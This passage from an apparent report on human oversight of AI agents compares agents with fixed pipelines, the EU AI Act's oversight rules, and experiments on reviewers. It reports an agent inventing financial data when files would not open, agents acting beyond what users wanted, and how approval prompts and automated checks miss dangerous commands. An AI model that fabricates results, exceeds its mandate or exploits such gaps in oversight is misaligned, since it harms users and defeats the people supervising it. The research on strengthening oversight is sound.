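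Microsoft ties the form of oversight to who decides what happens next. It recommends approval prompts on individual tools when the model decides, and gates at defined points when the developer decides. It also says that most production systems combine the two designs, but it cites no evidence for this or for its advice. According to another Microsoft page, these pauses let people review sensitive actions. AWS makes a similar division, in which the risk of the action determines whether a person must approve it and the system's design determines how the software pauses.

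### Relaxing review as trust grows

OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A design on the AWS Architecture Blog applies this idea by having software score an agent on five dimensions. A sustained score places the agent in one of four autonomy tiers. Human overrides and the results of planted tests feed back into the score.

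Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, set oversight by type of task. It scored each kind of IT support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, but Dayos may revisit that as safeguards improve.

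The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Its claim that every action in the first group is reversible also seems optimistic. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, Dayos can withdraw the access, but it can't undo what the person has already read.

The earlier refund figures ($400 per wrong refund, $1 per review and an 80% catch rate) give a rough idea of how long a good record should be, which none of these sources specifies. Review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1 ÷ (400 × 0.8), or about 0.31%. At exactly that rate, the reviewer would find an error in about one refund in 400. The chance of finding none in *n* refunds is 0.9975*ⁿ*, which drops below 5% at about 1,200 refunds. The shop would therefore want about 1,200 consecutive refunds without a detected error before it stopped reviewing them.

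A busy shop might reach that number within weeks. For an action that could cost $40,000, the same calculation gives about 120,000 clean reviews, which few organisations would ever reach. A track record is most useful for frequent actions that risk modest losses, and it may become much less useful when the developer changes the model or adds a tool.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification depends largely on what a system is for. A system that screens job applicants can be high-risk whether it is a pipeline or an agent, while one that issues refunds for kettles probably isn't. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category and that the Act's general definitions cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents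 preliminary. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Like most statutes, the article cites no evidence for these requirements.

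Article 14 doesn't define "level of autonomy". If it means freedom to choose steps, an agent that screens applicants needs more oversight than a pipeline that does the same job. If it means running without human involvement, an unattended pipeline may need more oversight than an agent that keeps consulting a recruiter. IMDA's definition covers both meanings, since it includes the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

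These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the dates as changed by the AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review says these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The deadline for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

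When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule depends on the use and its stakes, so even a face-matching system that follows the same steps every time may need two people to confirm each match.

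### Should the law require approval of every action?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that rules should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It based this argument on its records of millions of interactions with its own models. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, it later added that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions.

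None of the guidance in the table calls for approval of every action. AWS lists universal review as a mistake, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The two-person rule for biometric matches comes closest, but it covers only one use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve each action by default. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, because users can change a default but not a legal requirement.

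Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. They may do so because nearly all the actions are harmless or because they barely look, so the figure doesn't show how much harm the prompts prevented. If users tune out the prompts, they probably catch few harmful actions. That is a good reason to ask them less often, but it doesn't show that the actions are safe without approval. The best defense of approval is to concede that requiring it for every action works badly, and to argue for requiring it only for some, such as payments and deletions.

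A legal requirement can also protect people who have no say in the settings. A clinic receptionist who turns off approval prompts saves time, but patients are harmed if the agent emails their records to the wrong address. If the clinic's owner doesn't have to pay for that harm, the owner may accept more risk than is acceptable for the patients. Anthropic's finding that users dislike frequent prompts doesn't address this problem.

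Enforcement is another difficulty. An inspector can check fairly easily whether someone approved each payment, but it's harder to establish whether a supervisor could have intervened. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A clerk who approves everything without looking would pass a checklist, so a rule that requires approvals may be easy to enforce and still achieve little. Anthropic's preferred standard is closer to what matters, but regulators would need the costlier tests to enforce it.

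Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells agents and customers get less use out of an agent when they must approve each step. That doesn't refute its argument. IMDA doesn't sell agents and also rejects constant review, although many of the companies it consulted build or sell them. Anthropic's evidence needs more caution than its argument, because Anthropic holds the records and decides what to publish. Anthropic also concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That conclusion is based partly on tests of how difficult a task a model can complete, and a model that can complete a task may still be unsafe to leave alone with it. Anthropic does acknowledge that less oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want.

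As an alternative to approving each action, Claude Code offers Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's whole plan before it starts and can still interrupt later. One decision can then replace dozens of approval prompts. This works well if the plan shows the risky step, but Anthropic admits that agents often encounter things their plans didn't cover. A clerk might approve a plan to find the order, apply the refund rule and pay, without learning that the agent later searched under the customer's sister's name. An approval prompt before payment would give the clerk another chance to catch this if it showed whose order it was.

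## Experiments that run fixed and model-directed systems on the same tasks

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 ran more and less fixed systems on the same tasks, providing measurements that the guidance lacks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends that, where feasible, both systems use the same model and tools and differ only in what chooses the next step, because a stronger model or an extra tool could otherwise explain the result. It also recommends counting human review as a cost. Few of the experiments isolate the effect of how steps are chosen, and hardly any count the cost of review.

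### A script and an agent on a laboratory website

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated the downloading of mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which a breast specialist had been doing by hand for her patients. They built a script, in which programmers fixed every click, and an agent, in which the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite read each page and decided what to do. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

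Both logged in every time and found every patient registered with the laboratory. They differed in what they downloaded.

| Both rounds combined | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports collected, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents collected | 5 | 11 |
| Precision (share of downloads that were correct) | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Largest change in any accuracy measure between rounds | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
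| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

Schulz and colleagues also give both systems a 100% rate for downloading every expected report, which is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed.

All five of the agent's misses came in the first round. A week later, the website's layout hadn't changed, but the agent found every report, and the researchers haven't yet explained the difference. The script's five wrong downloads came from reading the wrong part of the page, and the researchers saw no more of these errors after correcting the code. The script's owner therefore has less to check after a repair, while the agent's owner can't tell whether next week's results will resemble those of the first round or the second. Two rounds are too few to show how much the agent's results usually vary.

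This result favours the fixed design, but the script contains no language model, so the experiment can't show how the agent's model would perform inside a fixed pipeline. The agent was also partly fixed, since code managed the patient queue, filtered exams by date and keyword, and saved each report. A website redesign might have stopped the script without stopping the agent, but none happened during the test.

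### Repairing errors by rule or by model

Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) compared ways of recovering from errors in *CAX-Agent*, and their result favours the model. Their system writes scripts for MAPDL, an engineering program that simulates how structures such as beams and pressure vessels respond to loads and heat. These scripts often fail, for example because the program can't divide a shape into the small elements needed for its calculations. The researchers ran 50 simple tasks three times under each of three recovery policies, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model throughout.

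With no recovery, the system stopped at the first failure and completed 69% of its 150 runs. With fixed rules, code matched the error to one of four prepared patches, such as doubling the size of the elements, and ran the script once more. This raised completion to 77%. With model-led recovery, the model read the error log and rewrote the script, with up to three retries. This raised completion to 93%. The model-led version finished 84% of its runs without human intervention, compared with none for the fixed-rule version.

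The version that handled its own failures gave the model the most control, yet it appears to have needed people least. This suggests that the need for people does not simply rise with the model's control. A fixed rule can repair only the failures that its author foresaw, and a person has to deal with the rest. The refund pipeline has the same weakness when the kettle turns out to be a gift.

The intervention figures, however, can't show how often a run really needed a person. The fixed rules scored zero because someone had to confirm each patch before the script ran again, and the researchers counted each confirmation as an intervention. The version with no recovery also scored zero, even though it had no patches to confirm and completed most of its runs.

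The model also had more attempts. About 31% of runs failed without recovery. On that basis, the rules rescued about a quarter of the failures with one retry, and the model about three quarters with up to three. If each retry had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 38% for the model and 26% for the rules. Three retries at the rules' rate would have brought completion to about 88%. That estimate is probably too high, because a patch that fails once may fail again in the same way. Still, it suggests that extra attempts explain a good part of the gap.

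Lin and colleagues counted a run as complete if it produced at least one image of the results. Because such an image can be wrong, two people scored the output without knowing which policy had produced it. The main rater gave model-led recovery an average of 3.6 out of 4 and the fixed rules 3.2, so the model also led on quality.

The experiment tests only recovery, because code set the retry limit and controlled when to stop under every policy. The model-led version was a mostly fixed system with one model-directed part. Its success is a good reason to let a model repair failed scripts, but it doesn't show that an agent running the entire job would need less checking than a pipeline.

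Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, came closer to comparing whole systems. They planted errors in the code of five published studies, written in the statistics language R, to create 130 broken versions. A repair counted only if it restored the original results. In the fixed loop, a program ran the script, sent the model the error log, the published paper and the supporting code, and ran the model's corrected script, up to five times. The agents had 20 minutes to explore the project's files, edit them and rerun the analysis as they chose. Every system in the table uses the same model, Qwen3-Coder.

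| Hardest type of error planted | Fixed loop | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate, such as a missing variable | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents did better in every category, but they had more access to the project as well as more control over the steps. The fixed loop couldn't search the folders to find a file's actual location, which may be why the agents' lead was largest on the simplest errors. A pipeline that listed the project's files for the model might reduce the difference.

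The choice of agent mattered too. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 percentage points, although both were model-directed and used the same model. The choice of model could also matter more than the architecture. In the fixed loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 73.5% of the hardest cases, more than OpenCode did with Qwen3-Coder. An owner who knew only which system was fixed and which was model-directed could easily have guessed wrong about which would fail more often.

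The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an older comparison in software repair that had the opposite result. It describes Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates a bug, writes a repair and validates it, as more effective than agents that planned their own work. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison, so the ranking may no longer hold.

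### Giving an agent a procedure

Other researchers have kept the agent and changed how much of the method it receives in advance. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that does repetitive tasks on websites, such as searching for flights. The system first attempts a task and several variations of it. It turns the failures into checks, such as confirming that a text field shows the value the user asked for, and the successes into a list of steps and fallback actions. On later, similar tasks, the system compares a screenshot with each check. The agent retries a failed step up to three times before asking the user for help.

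The researchers tested this on 15 tasks and their variations, using GPT-4o throughout. The agent succeeded in 24.2% of runs when it had only the task description, 48.6% with a plain plan and 70.1% with the full procedure. With the checks but no fallback actions, it succeeded in 50.1%, so most of the gain over a plain plan depended on the tested fallback actions. These figures are approximate because a model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human rater on only 78% of a sample.

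This shows that a developer can make an agent much more reliable without taking away its control over individual steps. It isn't a comparison between an agent and a pipeline, because the agent still chose its own clicks.

Liu and colleagues also collected some evidence on human effort by having nine people watch recordings of the agent on six tasks and suggest any corrections. They made nine suggestions when the agent had the full procedure, 17 when it had a plain plan, and 17 when it had only the task description. Under the study's design, they saw 18 recordings of each version, so they made one suggestion for every two recordings with the full procedure and almost one per recording with each of the others. They commented after the runs had ended, so the counts don't show how often they would have had to step in.

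Their corrections also achieved little. Adding them to the full procedure raised its success rate on those tasks from 86.5% to 87.0%.

In an earlier part of the study, six people diagnosed the agent's failed runs and wrote guidance to correct it. They spent about five minutes per run on the diagnosis and another five on the guidance, for tasks that took the agent between one and three minutes. One of them remarked that writing such detailed instructions would take longer than doing the task.

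In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) changed only the written brief. The 12 tasks included comparing the beneficiaries in a client database with those named in a trust deed. A vague brief described the result the client wanted, while a detailed one added file locations, steps and the required format. The same GPT-4o agent completed two tasks with vague briefs and four with detailed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also passed 49% of the 49 intermediate checks with vague briefs and 69% with detailed ones.

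Milsom calls these "high-autonomy" and "low-autonomy" briefs, but the agent chose its own steps and ran without a user in both cases. Better instructions helped with calculations and record-keeping but made no difference to the success rate on three tasks in which the agent had to coordinate work across several programs, such as setting up a meeting with a colleague.

### Changing only the freedom to revise

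*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the model's control. A model writes a program that performs a task through a series of tool calls, and the program pauses during the run so that the same model can review it. In the strictest setting, the program always continues as written. An intermediate setting lets the model change the inputs to the next call, and the freest also lets it replace the rest of the program. The tools, permissions and starting point are the same in all three settings.

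Greater freedom had small and inconsistent effects. On 20 file-handling tasks, the system completed 13 under the strictest setting. Under the freest, it completed 15 or 16 when the model reasoned at length during each review, but 10 to 13 when the model reviewed quickly. In a simulated household, the system completed two more tasks out of 87 with full freedom than under the strictest setting in one set, and seven fewer out of 134 in another. On 585 tasks involving everyday apps, it completed 416 with full freedom and 414 under the strictest setting. Rewritten programs received extra tool calls, which may explain part of that difference.

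The totals were similar, but letting the model rewrite its program helped greatly on some tasks and hurt greatly on others. In one task, the original program read student records one at a time and used up its 100 permitted calls. A model allowed to rewrite the program switched to reading the records in batches and finished in 18 calls. In a file-sorting task, the model rewrote its program 35 times and ran out of calls. When the researchers kept only the first rewrite and let the agent continue normally, it finished in 77 calls.

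The strictest setting still let the model make new plans whenever a program ended, so it wasn't a true fixed pipeline. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, fixed the whole sequence. A controller took the agent through four steps and allowed one tool at each. Two small models each calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract, with 100 runs for each combination of model and task.

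Both the free and the controlled agents succeeded in at least 97% of runs. Across four combinations, the controller made runs more likely to match exactly in one, made them less likely to match in two, and had no clear effect in the fourth. Dhage traced this to the wording of the agents' plans, since the free agents already used the same tools in nearly the same order. When he also required plans in a set format and logged a standard version of them, 98% to 100% of runs matched, but that logging step automatically removes differences in wording. For short, linear tasks like these, or a routine kettle refund, a free agent may behave much like a pipeline.

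### Success, consistency and severity

Average success is the most common measure in these experiments, but it can be hard to interpret. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a fixed procedure found 158 datasets in a collection of research papers, and an agent that could retry found 165 to 168. Without a complete answer key, the extra records could be real datasets or mistakes, and someone would have to check them.

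Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how a system fails, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If a system succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and they average this over all tasks. Two systems can both succeed half the time and still score differently, since one that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0.

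A task can need much less checking when the system's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two refund systems each get 95% of refunds right. One mishandles every gift order, and gifts make up 5% of orders. The other makes its mistakes at random. A clerk who catches 80% of errors can stop four of the first system's five mistakes per hundred refunds by reviewing only the gift orders. She has to review all hundred refunds to stop four of the second system's mistakes. At $1 per review, this costs the shop $5 for the first system and $100 for the second.

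The shop saves this money only if it knows that gifts are the problem. Until the shop knows this, a consistent system may repeat the same expensive mistake hundreds of times.

The evidence that fixed systems are more consistent is mixed. The script on the laboratory website varied less than the agent, but Dhage's controller varied little except in the wording of plans. Agents seem to vary most on complicated work. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, and that variation was greatest on tasks spanning several applications. Fixing the plan may not reduce this variation, since agents that reused one plan across runs did not consistently become more reliable in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

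In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which used 19 tasks with simulated tools, agents were more often correct when they called tools in a similar order from run to run. Using similar inputs did not predict correctness. An owner could run a task several times in a sandbox and treat a changing order as a possible warning sign that the task should go to a person. This check would miss a system that follows the same wrong procedure every time.

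Severity most directly affects how much oversight a system needs, because its owner is trying to limit harm, not the number of errors. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by agents are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk much as the earlier refund model does, multiplying the probability that a system breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

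Comparisons between systems seldom distinguish errors by how much harm they could cause. A missed mammography report and a duplicate download each count as one error in Schulz and colleagues' accuracy figures, though the missed report could matter far more to a patient. An engineer will notice a simulation that crashes, but may rely on one that finishes with the wrong answer. In Milsom's tests, the agent sometimes invented financial data when it couldn't open the real files. A made-up balance is more dangerous than an unfinished report because a client might act on it.

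Measurements of human effort are just as scarce.

| Comparison | What differed apart from who chose the steps | Human effort recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | The script used no model | None |
| Lin and colleagues | The model had more attempts at repair | An intervention rate, partly set by the design |
| Shah and colleagues | The agents could explore and edit more files | None |
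| Liu and colleagues | The procedure and checks; the agent chose its steps throughout | Corrections that people offered after the runs |
| Milsom | The brief; the agent chose its steps throughout | None |
| Ning and colleagues | Extra tool calls in one set of tests | None |
| Dhage | Checks on outputs, with limited retries | None |

Only two of the seven comparisons recorded any human effort, and neither measured how much harm a reviewer prevented. To measure this, researchers could adapt the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed, which adds human involvement until an agent reaches a target. They would assign a loss to each kind of error, run both designs with increasing amounts of review, and find the least review that keeps each design's losses below the same limit.

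## Experiments on the people who approve and monitor AI actions

The refund calculations so far have mostly used the assumption that a clerk who reviews payments catches 80% of the bad ones. Experiments suggest the real figure can be far lower, especially when someone must approve a long series of mostly harmless actions.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, auto mode automatically checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,053 paid testers that helped justify the change.

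The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

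The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

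Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that it missed. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they provide no evidence that people tend to catch the commands the check misses.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits the loss of attention that developers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard this fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

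Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. The decline may also be partly because less careful testers clicked through more prompts and so made up more of the group that saw the command late.

### How far the result can be trusted

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so chance is a smaller concern than the artificial setting. That setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no work of their own to lose and, because they didn't know the code well, may not have realised that a command would destroy something important. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

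Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after a scare or how well they would do if dangerous commands were common.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and an automated check may work best on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier tests, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, included less obvious cases. The check missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported, and attributes the difference to the different kind of work.

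A catch rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In the earlier tests, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't report how often the 1,053 testers refused harmless commands.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he points out that the automated check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment compares the automated check with people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, and a specialist with time to study one important change might do much better than they did.

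The experiment didn't include a fixed pipeline, so it can't show directly whether people review a pipeline's actions better than an agent's. But the likely causes of the misses don't depend on who chooses the steps. A clerk who sees 300 refunds a day at a pipeline's checkpoint, nearly all of them correct, is in much the same position as a programmer approving commands. Checking the same few fields is easier than checking a new command each time, but the repetition could also lead her to stop reading.

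### What a low catch rate means for refunds

In the earlier example, each wrong refund cost the shop $400 and each review cost $1. The pipeline paid 0.5% of refunds wrongly and the agent 2%. The table shows how much loss an average review would prevent if the clerk caught errors as rarely as the testers did.

| Catch rate | Refund pipeline | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as assumed earlier | $1.60 | $6.40 |
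| 17%, as early in a session | $0.34 | $1.36 |
| 13.6%, the testers' overall rate | $0.27 | $1.09 |
| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | $0.10 | $0.40 |

At 13.6%, reviewing the pipeline saves $0.27, which no longer covers its $1 cost. Reviewing the agent saves barely more than it costs on average, and it would lose money once the clerk was tired. These figures are only illustrative, because a clerk may judge refunds better than a tester judges commands.

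A review can save little because errors are rare, because they are cheap or because the reviewer misses them, so a small saving doesn't show that the pipeline is safe without review. In the table, only the catch rate changed. The pipeline makes five wrong payments per 1,000 refunds, which lose $2,000 without review. With the ineffective clerk, the losses are about $1,730 and the reviews cost another $1,000. Dropping the reviews saves money, but an owner who can accept losses of only $500 per 1,000 refunds still needs much better checking than this clerk provides.

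A low catch rate can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,200 of the pipeline's refunds, of which six are wrong on average. The chance that she finds no errors is below 1% if she catches 80% of them, but 44% if she catches 13.6%. An owner who relaxes review after a long clean record could therefore be doing so because the clerk missed errors.

The shop can measure how many errors its clerk catches by planting wrong refunds in her queue, much as the experimenters planted commands, and blocking any she approves before the money is sent. A hundred planted errors, spread over several weeks, would easily distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 80%. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate her catch rate.

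### Editing the plan or approving the steps

A developer can involve people earlier than an approval prompt does, after the agent has made a plan but before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement on 248 people. In the study's system, a model wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

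Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks. The model's original plans were flawed for three of them (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (changing an alarm, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan). The table gives the share of correct results overall and on three of the tasks.

| What the person could change | All six tasks | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarm (correct plan) | Trip (correct plan) |
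|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| The actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

More involvement didn't reliably improve the overall results, and the differences in the first column could be due to chance. Two of the tasks show why. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, but the system could carry out only one action per step. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and few of them succeeded. The alarm plan was already correct, so edits couldn't improve it and could make it worse.

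In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action gave people a chance to notice this, and accuracy rose from 6% to 23%, though more than three quarters of the trips still went wrong. Editing the plan didn't help, because the mistake came later. A check is therefore useful only if it comes when the error is visible and the person can still correct it.

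The results also show a risk in approving a whole plan at the start, as in Claude Code's Plan Mode. Across all the groups, 717 attempts had a plan of the highest quality, but 235 of them ended in the wrong result. In nearly all of those failures, the model either supplied a wrong detail, such as an incorrect date, or failed to produce a usable action. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so today's agents would probably follow a good plan more accurately.

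The findings about participants' judgement may apply better to present systems than the findings about the model's mistakes. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Averaged over all six tasks, participants in every group were right about half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting every plan. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only about 13% of answers expressed distrust of a flawed one. This is close to the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the tasks and questions were very different. One participant said that the planning was hard and that the default plans "looked fine".

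People who helped with the planning reported more mental effort and frustration, and involvement at either stage made participants less confident in the result. The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid the group involved at both stages for an extra ten. Participants had little at stake, since the money in the tasks was imaginary and the bonus was £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. They might have read the credit card plan more carefully if the $12,000 payment had been their own money.

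All four groups used the same kind of system, in which the model wrote a plan and then had to follow it. The study therefore tests where to put a human check within that design, but not how a fixed pipeline compares with an agent that changes its plan as it goes.

### When to interrupt a task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar limit to plans when 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve people's chances of correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment required a decision from them, so adding controls helps little if the moment looks routine.

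The timing of checks can also affect how much work they create. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates the schedule that takes the least time. When a check reveals a problem, the user returns to the last point she approved, searches the later steps for the error and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there. Frequent checks waste time if nothing is wrong, but late ones leave more steps to search and redo. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, a single check at the end reveals a problem in 40% of runs, and the user may have to search all ten steps. Another check after the fifth step limits any search to five.

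The best schedule puts checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In one example, the agent gets each of its first two steps right 70% of the time and its last three 85% to 90% of the time. After approving the first step, the user checks after the second and third steps, then lets the last two run without a check between them.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated schedule and a single check at the end. The calculated schedule reduced the time per task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

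This gain in speed may not improve safety, because the calculation assumes that users who check a faulty result always notice the fault. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people reviewed five tasks each and missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials. They did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, probably partly because they were looking for errors and made corrections in 33 of the trials, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among harmless ones. Reviewers may therefore do worst when a system rarely fails.

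The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. An agent can correct a shopping cart, but it may not be able to recover money paid to a stranger, so a refund needs to be checked before it is paid, however reliable the earlier steps are.

Architecture matters for this kind of scheduling because the owner needs to know how many steps remain and how reliable each one is. A pipeline's steps are fixed, so the owner can estimate their reliability from past runs and set the schedule once. If an agent changes its plan halfway through, as it may, the software must recalculate the schedule from new and less certain estimates. The pipeline's owner can therefore place checks better, although the person at each check may still miss the error.

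Making errors easier to find doesn't necessarily solve that problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The display could even do harm if the extra confidence leads a reviewer to take on more cases.

Reviewers may stop more dangerous actions if they are asked to approve fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in the model, sending her too many actions can reduce safety. Suppose, using figures from Anthropic's experiment, that a programmer catches 17% of dangerous commands when she has seen only a few prompts, but 5% when she has already seen 50. A filter that sends her only the riskiest actions will hide some dangerous commands from her. But if it keeps her catch rate near 17%, she will stop more dangerous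 commands overall as long as the filter passes on at least 30% of them. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline. Even at 17%, she would miss most of the dangerous commands she saw.

### Older research on supervising automation

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI agents existed. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, as when the testers approved a dangerous command, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, as when participants left both currency transactions in a single step of the plan.

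Other researchers have studied how performance changes as a machine takes over more of the work. A machine may only gather information, or it may also analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Researchers call the machine's share the degree of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together did better and people had less to do while the machine worked, but people did worse when it failed because they had lost track of what was happening. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

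The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by their degree of automation and correlated that ranking with how well people performed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed. The correlations were stronger in experiments that compared machines that only supplied information or analysis with machines that chose the action: 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments.

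Degree of automation is closer to autonomy than to architecture. A pipeline that decides on refunds and pays them is as highly automated as an agent that does the same, so the lumberjack effect would predict similar trouble for a clerk who has to take over from either. It would predict less trouble if the system only collected the order details and the clerk chose the refund herself. For its largest payments, a shop could ask the clerk to decide on an amount before she sees the system's proposal. That would take longer than pressing "approve", but it would require her to look at the order.

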